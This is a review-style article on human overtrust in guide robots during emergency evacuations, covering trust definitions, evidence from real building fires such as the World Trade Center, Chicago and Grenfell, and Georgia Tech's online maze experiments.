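# Overtrust in Malfunctioning Guide Robots During Emergency Evacuations

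## Guide robots, trust and overtrust

A guide robot is a mobile robot that directs people to an exit by moving, pointing, speaking or showing signs. Researchers have built such robots for emergencies in buildings, mostly fires, and have tested whether people go where the robots direct them. In many of the experiments, a person follows the robot through a building and it makes an obvious mistake. Then an alarm sounds, and the robot points somewhere other than the exit the person already knows, which is usually the door they came in by.

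In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) reported that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed a robot during a staged fire at Georgia Tech, although half of them had just watched it guide badly. In earlier online simulations, by contrast, most people abandoned a robot that had made a mistake.

### Why build a guide robot

Firefighters take time to arrive, and some fires are by then too severe for them to enter. Employees who know the building may not want to risk their lives searching it. In *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2013) suggest filling this gap with robots that already work in the building, cleaning floors or serving food, and could switch to guiding people as soon as the alarm goes off.

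A guide robot might also have better information than fixed signs and loudspeakers provide. An ordinary exit sign shows the same arrow whether or not smoke fills the stairwell behind it. Announcements can be harmful. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, recalls that loudspeakers in the World Trade Center in 2001 told people to return to their desks. Wagner, a roboticist and co-author of the Georgia Tech experiment, thinks the most realistic benefit may simply be getting people to leave. After the 1993 bombing of the same buildings, some occupants were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. A robot could urge these people individually to leave while sending camera images to the fire crews.

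The machines in the experiments could do much less. The Georgia Tech robot was a customised Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research platform, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, its red lights and the white arms that served as pointers, and reports that a hidden researcher controlled it. The robot had no part in choosing the route, whatever participants supposed it knew about the fire.

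Robots can be designed to give instructions that people mostly understand. *Assessment of robot guidance modalities conveying instructions* (2014) showed 192 participants recordings of simulated robots with different signs and arms. Participants understood 75.8% of instructions from the best design, which had a changing display and gesturing arms. Making guide robots autonomous was harder. In 2021 Wagner rated the possible designs by technology readiness level, an engineering scale that runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). He gave 5 to 6 to a robot that drives to a fixed spot and directs evacuees, 4 to 5 to a team of robots that pass evacuees from one to the next, and 3 to a robot that leads people all the way out, which to his knowledge existed only in simulation. All of them would typically need a map of the building in advance. If someone has closed a corridor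 since the map was last updated, the robot may send people toward an exit they can no longer reach.

Wagner's first design principle is to do no harm. He would rather have no guide robots than ones that may add to an evacuee's risk. Another of his principles is that the robot should act as an authority figure, because people often ignore alarms. These principles can conflict, since a more convincing robot does more damage when it is wrong.

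At first the researchers worried mainly that people would not follow the robots. The 2013 paper by Robinette and colleagues is largely about how to win trust, for instance by painting the robot red like fire equipment, since people more readily obey requests from someone in uniform. It treats the "overly trusting" evacuee as one of several special cases. According to Engadget, Robinette told reporters after the staged fire that the team had expected people to trust the robot too little and had thought it would need to prove the robot trustworthy.

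### Trust, and why it needs risk

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of this research builds on, defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See describe a definition by the management scholar Roger Mayer and co-authors as the most widely used. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) keeps the core of both definitions but defines trust as a belief that another agent will act to reduce one's risk when one's outcome depends on that agent. Wagner and his co-authors chose "belief" and "risk" over "attitude" and "vulnerability" because a robot can compute with probabilities and losses.

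Their standard example is the trust fall, in which one person leans back and another catches them. Leaning back over a mattress takes little trust, because the faller is unlikely to be hurt if the catcher walks away. If the faller is pushed, trust isn't involved, because they had no choice. Trust therefore requires that something is at stake, that the outcome depends on the other agent, and that the person can decline.

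An evacuee facing a guide robot fits the pattern. She must decide before she can know whether the robot will find the exit. If she follows, her safety depends on the robot; if she goes her own way, it largely does not. The 2013 paper by Robinette and colleagues puts illustrative values on the outcomes from her point of view:

| | Robot guides safely | Robot guides badly |
|---|---|---|
| She follows | 0 | −20 |
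| She ignores it | −5 | −5 |

The −5 is the loss from searching for an exit alone, and the −20 is the loss from staying in a burning building while following a lost robot. Wagner and colleagues define risk as the possible loss multiplied by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the robot guides badly, following it has an expected loss of 20 × *p*, and ignoring it has a loss of 5 whatever *p* is. With these numbers, the evacuee does better by following the robot as long as *p* is below one in four.

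If a robot has just taken a bad route to a meeting room, she should raise her estimate of *p*, perhaps past that threshold. Wagner and colleagues therefore predicted that people in the staged fire would refuse to follow it.

But the threshold moves as well. Suppose smoke makes searching alone much more dangerous, raising its penalty from 5 to 15. Following is then the better choice until the robot is wrong three times out of four. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2014), in *Modeling Human-Robot Trust in Emergencies*, separate the effect of danger in the surroundings, such as smoke or gunshots, which should generally make people more willing to follow, from that of anything alarming about the robot, such as a collision with an obstacle, which should make them less willing. An evacuee who follows a poor guide through smoke may therefore be reasoning well. Her choice is harder to justify if she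 knows of a clear exit nearby, which is why the experiments usually provide one.

Wagner and colleagues tested whether this definition matches what people ordinarily mean by trust. They collected 1,920 online responses from 128 people to short stories about two characters who faced decisions about investing, hiring or finding their way. When a story met the conditions for trust, 93% of responses agreed that the choice showed trust. When a story was designed not to meet them, only 66% agreed with the theory that the choice did not show trust. People seem to see trust in some situations that the definition excludes, so participants who say they trusted a robot may not have trusted it in the defined sense.

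### Overtrust

Overtrust is relying on a robot because one underestimates how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, or both. Wagner and Nayyar (2018) proposed this definition in *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust*, where they break down the risk equation to find where a person's judgement can fail. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) adopt the same definition for their virtual reality experiments in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*.

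The table above can show both failures. One evacuee thinks the robot has a 10% chance of guiding badly, so she expects to lose 2 by following it, which is better than losing 5 by evacuating alone. If the true chance is 50%, her expected loss is actually 10. Another evacuee correctly judges the chance to be 50% but imagines that a wrong turn means a short detour, with a loss of 4 instead of 20. He also expects to lose 2, so he follows the robot. An observer couldn't tell from their behavior that the first evacuee needs to learn about the robot and the second about fires.

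The harm term is especially hard to apply to experiments. Wagner and colleagues report that several participants in the staged fire said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. The participants were right, because the smoke came from a smoke machine in a university building, but the same judgment could be fatal in a real fire.

Lee and See define overtrust differently, as trust that exceeds what the system can do. Their definition covers the chance of error but not the stakes. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues (2021) criticize the field for lacking any shared framework. A more familiar kind of overtrust develops when people stop checking a machine because it has never failed. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) study this kind in *The Development of Overtrust*. The guide robot case is stranger because people followed the robot right after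 watching it fail.

### Following and trusting

Following a robot means going where it directs, which is behaviour that an experimenter can count. Trust is a state of mind that may or may not be the reason a person follows. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour, with factors such as workload and lack of time intervening at each step. They call trust an attitude and Wagner calls it a belief, but on either account it comes before the behaviour.

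People may follow a robot they distrust or refuse to follow one they trust. Wagner and colleagues report that in one online maze that paid a bonus for a quick exit, participants often said they had lost trust in a bad robot but used it again because they thought a poor guide was better than none. A parent, on the other hand, may believe that the robot knows the way out and still refuse to leave without a missing child. Robinette and colleagues included this case in their 2013 paper, with a large penalty for following the robot.

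Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recorded both what participants chose and what they said about their choice. Participants could also answer that trust was not involved in the decision, an option added after people in pilot studies took "I did not trust the robot" to mean active distrust. The researchers suggest that people who follow the robot without reporting trust may do so because it is novel. People who report trust but do not follow may be giving a polite answer.

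A harder problem arises when the person never notices the alternative. On Wagner's account, an evacuee trusts the robot only if she recognises that she could do something else. Many people in the staged fire appear to have missed the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot, and Wagner and colleagues concede that whether trust was involved is "open to debate". Holbrook and colleagues nonetheless measure overtrust by how far people follow the robot, after telling participants that they may use any visible exit. That instruction helps, but the percentage of people who follow is still a measure of behaviour, and inferring trust from it requires other evidence.

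### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a robot matches the robot's reliability at the task. Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust as a diagonal line, overtrust above it and distrust below. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

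The phrase "at the task in hand" matters because a robot that cannot find a meeting room might still have the fire exits stored correctly. An evacuee who thought so would have a defensible reason to follow it. Wagner and colleagues list this among the possible explanations of their result, although most participants recognised the earlier mistake. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it reflects what each part of a system can do, and temporally specific when it reflects changes from moment to moment.

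A single decision is also not enough to show that someone's trust is badly calibrated. The researcher has to know how often the robot would be wrong, and a staged fire does not show this. In the main Georgia Tech scenario, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, so the people who followed it were heading for a way out, though a less familiar one. The argument that they overtrusted the robot depends on what they had seen it do beforehand.

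### Four kinds of malfunction

What they had seen varied between experiments, and "malfunction" covers four quite different events.

The most common error is circuitous guidance, in which the robot reaches the goal by an obviously roundabout route. In the online mazes of Robinette and colleagues, an efficient robot found the exit within 30 seconds and a circuitous one took 90. A robot can also guide the evacuee to the wrong destination, so that she doesn't reach the exit. In the mazes, this robot drove straight to a corner with no exit and stopped there. In the staged fires, the robot made both errors, leading some people into the wrong room and circling twice before it went on to the right one.

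In a breakdown, the robot stops working. Georgia Tech describes an experimenter telling several participants that the robot had broken down, which is much harder to excuse than a detour. Finally, the robot may give a wrong direction during the emergency, for instance by pointing towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. The evacuee can then see the error directly, without inferring anything from past performance. According to Georgia Tech, only errors of this kind made participants question the robot, and some followed it even then.

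Any of these errors counts as a trust violation only if the person notices it, because a trust violation is an event that gives a person reason to trust the robot less. People do not always notice, and Robinette and colleagues had to discard several malfunctions after pilot tests for this reason. People watched one robot collide with a wall repeatedly without understanding that it had failed. Some participants followed another robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere in the maze except where the exit was.

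## What people do in real building fires

Whether people follow a guide robot too readily in a fire depends partly on how readily they follow other guidance, such as an alarm, a loudspeaker announcement, a sign or a colleague holding a door. Researchers reconstruct how people behaved from interviews, questionnaires, emergency calls and security video. Surveys of survivors probably understate how often people obeyed bad advice, because they exclude those who died after following it.

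Most of the figures below come from two investigations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) telephoned and interviewed 803 survivors from the World Trade Center's towers, chosen at random from lists of people with entry badges. *Occupant Behavior and Evacuation during the Chicago Cook County Administration Building Fire* (Proulx and Reid, 2006) reports a survey of staff from a 36-storey office building where a fire killed six people in October 2003. Of the 551 who replied, 89 had been inside during the fire.

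### From the first cue to the stairs

Kuligowski (2009), in *The Process of Human Behavior in Fires*, describes evacuation as a process in which people take in cues, interpret them, decide what to do and then act. The cues can be hard to interpret. When the Chicago staff first noticed something unusual, 30% thought it was a fire or another emergency, about 30% thought it was a minor problem, and about 30% had no idea what it was. Only 14% believed the situation was extremely serious.

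People who are unsure look for confirmation. Researchers call this stage milling. The second plane hit the World Trade Center's south tower 16 minutes after the first hit the north tower. In the south tower, 75% of survivors talked to others before leaving their floor. More than half gathered their belongings, a third searched for other people, and 6% carried on working. After the north tower was hit, one survivor there went back to the fax machine to resend documents that had not gone through. Documentaries had convinced this person that the building was safe.

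All this takes time. Half the survivors from the lower and middle floors of the north tower left their floor within three minutes, but near the impact it took five minutes for half to leave, and a few people took more than half an hour. In NIST's statistical model, smoke, debris and shaking led people to seek more information and then to make preparations, which delayed them. The Chicago staff took an average of five minutes to set off and about six more to reach safety. Preparation therefore took a little under half of their total time, compared with two-thirds in a rule of thumb from Fire Engineering's *Evaluating the Human Factor on the Fireground*. Wagner hoped a robot could shorten this delay by urging people to leave.

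### Why people ignore alarms

Fewer than 1% of survivors from the north tower said they left because they heard a fire alarm. Facilitiesnet's *3 Fire Safety Myths* gives four common reasons why people ignore alarms: they don't recognise the signal, don't know what to do about it, have heard too many false alarms, or can't hear it. Proulx (2001) reported in *Study Shows Low Public Recognition of the Temporal-Three Evacuation Signal* that people often don't recognise even the standard evacuation signal, a repeated pattern of three pulses.

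Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore alarms altogether. An airport employee told a writer for NFPA Journal (2017) that alarms went off so often that skycaps ignored them unless a radio call confirmed an emergency, and kept pushing passengers with limited mobility through the supposed fire area. If 99 alarms in 100 were false, a skycap would be right to expect the next one to be false, but he may still be taking a large risk by ignoring it, since one in 100 would signal a real fire.

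People can also ignore smoke. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had participants fill in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or with two other people. After a few minutes, according to CNM's psychology course text, the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. Khan (2021), in *Human Response During Fire Events*, reports that 75% of people who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those whose two companions stayed passive.

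The course text suggests that people unconsciously count on others to deal with the problem. They may also take the others' calm as evidence that there is no problem. Either way, the presence of two unresponsive people strongly affected how participants treated a cue they could plainly see. Other people's behavior can also prompt people to leave. In the south tower, 11% of survivors gave the departure of friends or co-workers as their main reason for leaving, and one of them told NIST that seeing others go had made it unnecessary to investigate.

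### Panic, familiar people and familiar doors

Rita Fahy and Guylène Proulx call it a myth that crowds panic in a fire, fleeing irrationally and fighting each other for the exit. They analysed published accounts by 435 people from the two World Trade Center towers for NIST, and in 154 of the accounts, survivors mentioned that the people around them were calm. People were also calm after the 1993 bombing, when they walked down crowded, smoky stairwells in total darkness. Fahy and Proulx say people stayed orderly in 1993 because they did not think the danger was especially severe, and because they were among colleagues and friends, which encouraged them to help one another instead of competing.

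People in fires feel stress, which Fahy and Proulx regard as a normal reaction that prompts them to act. People in fires also have to decide quickly, with poor information and a great deal at stake. A choice that looks foolish to an investigator with a floor plan may have been sensible for someone who could see only ten metres of corridor.

In 1985, the British researcher Jonathan Sime proposed the affiliation model as an alternative to the panic account. According to the model, people move towards familiar people and places. Separated group members try to find each other before they leave, and they tend to go out by a way they already know. Khan's review also finds that evacuees are more likely to use familiar routes. *Social attachment shapes emergency responses*, a survey of 141 people after a fire, found that those who had someone close to them nearby tended to delay leaving.

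The office fires only partly support the claim about doors. About two-thirds of survivors in each tower said they chose a stairwell because it was the closest, and roughly one in five said they followed others. In Chicago, 61% took the closest stairwell and 25% took the one they had used in training. The stairwell closest to a person's desk is often also the one she knows best, so these answers don't show whether people chose it out of habit or because it was close. If people prefer familiar exits as strongly as Sime thought, a robot would have trouble getting them to use an unfamiliar one. This is partly why it was so surprising that all 26 people in the main Georgia Tech experiment followed their robot.

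*An Overview of Behaviour in Fires* attributes the main differences in behaviour between fires more to the type of "place" than to differences in personality. The term comes from the psychologist David Canter and covers a building's social organisation as well as its physical form. A nurse on a ward and a guest in a hotel have different duties and know different doors, so figures from offices may not apply to either.

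### The south tower: an instruction to go back

The first plane hit the north tower of the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. on September 11, 2001. People in the south tower could see fire and falling debris, but their own building was intact, and many wanted someone to tell them what to do. Those who called the Port Authority police, the force responsible for the complex, were clearly told to leave. At 8:49 an officer told a caller from the securities firm Morgan Stanley that everybody should get out, and at 8:53 a caller on the 95th floor heard the same.

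At 9:00 a loudspeaker announcement from the lobby contradicted this advice. It told occupants that the fire was in the other tower, that theirs was secure and that they should return to their offices. Some people took this as an order, others as reassurance that they could go back if they wanted. Two minutes later a second announcement said people could begin an orderly evacuation if conditions on their floor warranted it. The second plane hit less than a minute later. At some point a guard in the lobby also sent a lift full of people back up to their floor.

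Most survivors did not wait for permission to leave. Between 86% and 91% had begun to leave before the plane hit, most often because of what they had seen of the north tower. In the published accounts that Fahy and Proulx studied, 96 people mentioned the message to stay or return. Of these, 69 disregarded it and kept going, while 16 stayed or turned back. Those 16 had little time to get far before the impact, after which they all headed down again.

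By these numbers, about one person in six obeyed a wrong instruction, but the true share may have been much higher. Journalists had collected most of the accounts, and Fahy and Proulx warn that the results do not generalise to everyone in the towers. A bigger problem is that the accounts come from survivors. NIST estimates that 630 occupants of the south tower died, and that only 11 of them had started the morning below the 78th floor, the lowest floor the plane hit. Anyone who obeyed the announcement and went back to a desk on the 95th floor almost certainly died, and nobody knows how many people went back.

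### Chicago: the stairs and the lifts

The Cook County fire began in a storage room on the 12th floor just before 5 p.m. on a Friday, when about 250 people were still in the building. A security officer broadcast a message to evacuate the 12th floor. Two minutes later, a guard began telling everyone to leave by the stairs, not the lifts. She or her colleagues repeated similar messages every 15 seconds for two hours.

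Among the survey respondents, 36 heard the first message, though none of them was on the 12th floor. Eight set off anyway, and the rest talked it over or got ready to go. Of the 22 who heard a second message, usually an order to evacuate the whole building, 20 then started to leave. But respondents also had other reasons to leave. Most had smelled smoke by the time they left, and about a quarter said they left partly because they were going home for the day.

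They were less obedient about how to leave. Half the respondents tried to take a lift, although their training and a sign above every call button advised against it. Even among those who correctly said the procedure was to use the stairs, 54% tried a lift. Nearly all of those who had been about to go home tried a lift, apparently out of habit. According to the sign, the lifts were out of service in a fire, but they kept running, and people who used them reached the ground in 1.3 minutes on average, compared with almost nine minutes for those who took the stairs.

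People coming down the southeast stairwell met firefighters on the 12th floor who were about to attack the fire from the stairwell door. According to several accounts, the firefighters told them to go back up. Smoke then filled the stairwell above the fire, and the doors had locked behind people as they entered the stairwell. One person found an unlocked door on the 27th floor, wedged it open and shouted to the others. Firefighters later found six bodies between about the 20th and 24th floors.

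Proulx and Reid attribute the deaths to a combination of locked doors and firefighting from the stairwell. It is unclear how much obedience contributed. Three survey respondents turned back in that stairwell and survived. Two gave smoke as their reason, and the third mentioned an open door. Smoke was driving people upwards and firefighters were sending them the same way, so nobody can now say which the six who died were responding to.

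### Grenfell Tower: an instruction to stay

At Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017, the standing advice was to "stay put". A fire in one flat is not supposed to spread to others, so most residents should be safer at home than on the stairs. But the tower's flammable cladding allowed the fire to spread. By 01:27 it had climbed the outside of the building to the top, according to BBC's *Grenfell*.

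The London Fire Brigade kept to its "stay put" advice for another 80 minutes. According to a timeline in the Jersey Evening Post, the control room decided at 02:35 to tell callers to leave, and the commander at the scene revoked the "stay put" advice at 02:47. Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave* reports that Barbara Lane, an expert witness to the public inquiry, concluded that the strategy had failed almost 90 minutes before residents were told to leave. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, found that "the best part of an hour was lost", according to Legal Action Group's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry phase 1 report published*.

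By 01:50, with the advice still in force, 168 of the 297 people in the tower (57%) had escaped. These figures do not show how many people disobeyed the advice or how many followed it. Some who escaped may never have heard it or may have had smoke in their flats, and Lane noted that the tower had no alarm panel through which to reach everyone. Some who remained may have been unable to leave.

Going against the advice did not always help. While 77 people left Grenfell Tower between 01:15 and 01:31, 15 others went up to the top, where 14 of them died. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 83* reports that lawyers offered several explanations of why they went up, but none was conclusive.

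### How often people follow instructions

Compliance with voice announcements ranged from about one in six for the wrong message in the south tower to nine in ten for the second message in Chicago. The samples are too different to average, but the difference in compliance makes sense if people compare announcements with what they can see and smell. In Chicago the order to leave agreed with the smoke, while in New York the order to return conflicted with the sight of a burning building next door. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, write that people in some emergencies "blindly comply with obviously incorrect information". Survivors' accounts from the south tower mostly describe the opposite, but few people who complied blindly there would have survived to give an account.

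Human staff are harder to assess. In Chicago, 45% of respondents agreed that they left because someone told them to, most often a co-worker or supervisor and never a fire warden or firefighter. In the towers, 14% of survivors from the north and 21% from the south gave being told to evacuate as their main reason. These figures show how many of the people who left credited an instruction, but they cannot give a compliance rate because neither survey counted people who were told to leave and refused. Some people did refuse instructions. One survivor from the north tower opened a stairwell door, found smoke and shouted to about ten fleeing colleagues to come and look for another stairwell, but they would not listen.

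Signs seem to influence people least. In addition to the Chicago staff who tried the lifts, 48% of respondents did not know that the stairwell doors would lock behind them, although every one of those doors had a sign warning of it. *Gaps in Human Behaviour in Fires Research* (Kinkel, van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) lists failure to notice exit signs among the recurring findings of fire investigations since the 1950s. People may therefore follow a robot that moves and gestures instead of a sign simply because they see the robot. Engineers have tried to make signs more noticeable by having them change with conditions.

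None of these investigations measured how many people follow a standard exit sign when a member of staff points the other way, or how many follow a member of staff who has just got lost. Both comparisons would help in judging the robot experiments. No one has measured how often people follow robots in real fires either, because, as Nayyar and Wagner explain, emergencies are too rare and unpredictable for such trials to be practical. Research on the basic psychology is also incomplete. Kinkel and colleagues examined 17 review articles and found 37 research gaps, 16 of which concerned cognitive factors, including what shapes people's decisions before and during an evacuation.

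In real buildings, the closest equivalent to a guide with a record of errors is probably an alarm that keeps going off for no reason, which people learn to ignore. An alarm may be wrong dozens of times before a fire, whereas the robots in the experiments usually made their mistakes on a single trip a few minutes before the emergency. Still, based on experience with alarms, one would expect fewer people to follow a robot after it makes mistakes.

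## Online simulations in which an erring guide lost its followers

About half of the people who had a bad guide robot in an online simulated emergency refused to use it the next time, much as people give up on an unreliable alarm. The Georgia Tech researchers ran these simulations as browser games before they tried a real robot in a staged fire.

### A simulated shopping centre

The earliest simulation dates from 2012. Robinette and Howard, in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, emailed volunteers a link to an empty shopping centre, which they explored on their own computers with the arrow keys. Fifteen people finished, all male students. Each volunteer started near the front entrance and walked to a highlighted area at the back. When he arrived, grey smoke filled the view and an instruction to evacuate appeared on the screen. Each volunteer completed seven of these scenarios. In six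 of them, a robot appeared and pointed the way to one of three marked exits, all about equally far from the highlighted area.

Every volunteer followed the robot in at least two of the six scenarios, and five followed it in all six. Robinette and Howard had expected most volunteers to follow at first, out of curiosity, and few or none to follow every time. The robots never misled anyone, but some volunteers thought they had. Four said they stopped trusting the robot when it passed a clearly marked exit and went on to one further away. One suspected a robot of trying to deceive him. Another thought one of the two robot designs was faster and therefore more trustworthy, although both had the same programming.

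Six volunteers said they followed only until they understood the layout, then took whichever way seemed fastest. Someone evacuating the same building for the fifth time has little need for a guide, so the refusals don't necessarily show distrust. Robinette and colleagues later called the simulation "low stress and simple". Still, its results suggested that a robot could lose followers by seeming to make a mistake. The maze experiments published in 2017 tested this with robots that actually performed badly.

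### Two mazes and two incentives

For the maze experiments, Robinette and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. One experiment, with 106 participants, offered a money bonus for speed, and the other, with 129, simulated a threat to survival. The mazes looked like office floors, with corridors and rooms, and participants had to find the single exit without having seen the place before.

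After a practice run, participants chose whether to use a robot, went through a maze and answered questions about their choice. They then chose again and went through a different maze. The robot took an efficient route, a roundabout route or an incorrect route that ended in a corner with no exit. Participants didn't know that the robot would perform the same way in both rounds.

In the money experiment, anyone who got out within 30 seconds would earn a $1 bonus. After that the bonus shrank steadily, reaching zero at 90 seconds, about how long the circuitous robot took to find the exit. In the survival experiment, participants had 60 seconds to get out, with a countdown and the word "EMERGENCY!" in the middle of the screen. Anyone who followed the circuitous robot all the way would run out of time. The incorrect robot used about 30 seconds and stopped at least 30 seconds from the exit, so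 its followers also had almost no chance of getting out in time.

Before the first choice, the researchers showed everyone three example results. In the money experiment, people with a good robot typically earned $1, people with a bad one nothing, and people without a robot 50 cents. In the survival experiment, people with a good robot typically survived, people with a bad one typically did not, and about half of those without a robot survived. Taken at face value, these examples made using the robot the better choice in both experiments as long as it was less than 50% likely to guide badly. Without other evidence, one failure is a good reason to suspect that a robot fails more than half the time, though it doesn't prove it.

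### Who went back to a bad guide

In the first round, 85% of participants in the money experiment chose the robot, compared with 70% in the survival experiment. Many in the survival experiment explained their choice by saying they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. The researchers analysed only the people who had used the robot in the first round, and recruited until 30 such people had experienced each kind of guidance in each experiment. The table shows what these people did and reported in the second round.

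| Incentive | Guidance | Used the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Efficient | 83% | 80% |
| Money | Circuitous | 70% | 40% |
| Money | Incorrect | 70% | 40% |
| Survival | Efficient | 97% | 90% |
| Survival | Circuitous | 47% | 40% |
| Survival | Incorrect | 53% | 30% |

As the researchers had predicted, reported trust fell significantly among people who had a bad guide. It dropped by 53 percentage points in both experiments, from about 93% to 40% in the money experiment and from about 88% to 35% in the survival experiment. Among people who had an efficient guide, trust changed by no more than four points.

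People's choices changed less consistently. In the survival experiment, 50% of those with a bad guide used it again, compared with 97% of those with an efficient one, a highly statistically significant difference. In the money experiment, the figures were 70% and 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) write in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* that after a single mistake "most people will not follow the robot" in a later emergency. That fits their own simulation of an office evacuation, in which 71% of participants followed an efficient robot and 24% followed a circuitous one. But it overstates the results from the mazes, where at least half of the people with a bad guide used it again. However, the maze percentages exclude people who refused the robot from the start. If they had refused again, only about a third of all participants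 in the survival experiment would have used a robot that had just failed.

The researchers had also predicted that people would trust the incorrect robot less than the circuitous one, which at least reached the exit. The results did not support this. In the money experiment, the same number of people trusted each robot. In the survival experiment, 40% trusted the circuitous robot and 30% the incorrect one, a difference of three people. Robinette and colleagues conclude that how a robot fails does not matter. But with 30 people in each group, even a difference twice as large would not have been statistically significant, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect.

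### Trust and use

The remaining hypothesis was that, when a situation requires trust, people would both report trusting the robot and choose to rely on it. The researchers tested this with the phi coefficient, which measures how closely two yes-or-no answers are related. It is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when everyone who reports trust uses the robot and everyone else refuses it. In the second round, phi was 0.745 in the survival experiment, a strong correlation, and 0.422 in the money experiment.

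The correlation was weaker in the money experiment because many people used a robot they did not trust. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) reported in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, an earlier report on the same experiments, that 26% of participants in the money experiment and 12% in the survival experiment did this. The researchers interpreted the survival results as supporting the hypothesis.

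Participants reported their second-round trust after finishing the second maze, when those who had gone back to a bad robot had already seen it fail twice. The question was about their trust when they made their choice, but the second failure may have affected their answers. This effect was probably not large, because in the first round about nine in ten people said they had trusted the robot when they chose it, even though it had since failed them.

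### Money against survival

In the experiment where money was at stake, 20 people went back to a bad robot without reporting that they trusted it. Of these, 12 said they were curious, and only 2 said the robot did better than they would alone. When the researchers asked participants what motivated them most, 55 said money, 25 said time and 24 said fun.

Robinette and colleagues suspect that money is a flawed way to create risk in experiments of this kind, although it is the usual one. The sum may instead have been too small. In the researchers' examples, a participant who chose a bad robot instead of going alone stood to lose 50 cents, which people may be willing to pay to satisfy their curiosity. A larger bonus could have tested this, but neither experiment varied the amount.

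The fourth hypothesis in the 2015 report, which the 2017 paper dropped, was that the robot's performance would affect people's choices more in the emergency experiment than in the bonus experiment. The results fit it well. Bad guidance reduced use of the robot by 47 points relative to good guidance in the emergency experiment and by 13 points in the bonus experiment. But the experiments differed in more than the incentive. In the emergency experiment, the researchers called the maze a "building", said the study was about how people leave buildings, asked participants to act as they would in a real emergency, and gave the robot waving arms and signs that identified it as an emergency guide. Any of these changes could have contributed to the larger effect.

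Participants in the survival experiment seem to have taken the task seriously. Almost all of those who failed to get out in the first round vowed to survive the second, and some were upset with the robot or with themselves. But others compared the experience to chasing a high score in a video game. Curiosity was again the most common reason for going back to a bad robot, given by 13 of the roughly 30 people who did so, though it would probably lead few people in a burning building to follow a robot.

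The closer match between trust and use is also limited evidence of realism. It shows that people acted on what they said they believed about the robot, which they could also do in a game. In a real fire, they might be too frightened or hurried to do so.

### Failures that participants did not notice

The researchers tried several other kinds of failure in pilot studies but kept only the circuitous and incorrect robots. One discarded robot circled an obstacle, and people needed to see several loops before they realised anything was wrong. Another circled a large area, so nobody could recognise the loop until the robot had completed it, which could take several minutes. The third searched endlessly, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

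The fourth was the robot that kept driving into a wall. In 2014, Robinette, Wagner and Howard had called colliding with an obstacle an "obvious error", but people in the pilot study did not recognise it as one.

A malfunction that is obvious to a robot's designer may not be obvious to the person following it. The designer knows where the exit is and can compare the robot's path with the correct one. Without a map, the follower cannot distinguish a lost robot from one taking a long but correct route. She can recognise the failure only when something contradicts her expectations, such as time running out, passing through the same room again, or the robot stopping where there is no exit.

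The researchers kept the two types of failure that made the guide's poor performance evident within a minute or two, but some people still missed it. In the money experiment, six of the 60 people with a bad guide gave answers showing that they had not realised it performed poorly, and all six used it again. The count of people who followed a bad robot therefore includes both those who missed its errors and anyone who saw an error and dismissed it.

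The maze results probably overstate how readily evacuees would leave malfunctioning robots in general, because the researchers chose failures that people could notice. The researchers also measured refusal only between trips, when a screen asked participants whether they wanted the robot. An evacuee following a lost robot down a corridor would have to think of leaving it without being asked, which can take a long time, judging by the people who followed for 15 minutes.

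### What a simulation can show

The main strength of these experiments is that the researchers controlled the robot's performance, since a simulated robot makes only the errors they program. Within each experiment, people saw the same mazes and instructions whether their guide was good or bad, so the drop in trust can be attributed to the guidance. This control is harder to achieve with a physical robot. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016), in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, point out that if a robot in the control group malfunctions by accident, the researchers must discard the result and find another participant.

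Online experiments are also fast and cheap. A hundred people can each spend a minute with a simulated robot, giving researchers results within hours rather than the weeks a laboratory might need. The participants are more varied than the students who usually volunteer at universities, though they tend to be younger than the general population. However, researchers cannot control participants' surroundings, and someone may be watching television during the simulated emergency. Robinette and colleagues tried to catch inattentive participants by asking them to explain their choices and excluding those whose comments were missing or made no sense.

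Participants who "died" in the maze still collected the $2 fee. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that people sitting safely at home are unlikely to feel the adrenaline of a real emergency and may decide differently as a result. The mazes also had no marked exit or familiar front door, so a participant who refused the robot had to search an unknown building. This made going back to a bad guide easier to justify than it would be for someone who could see an exit sign.

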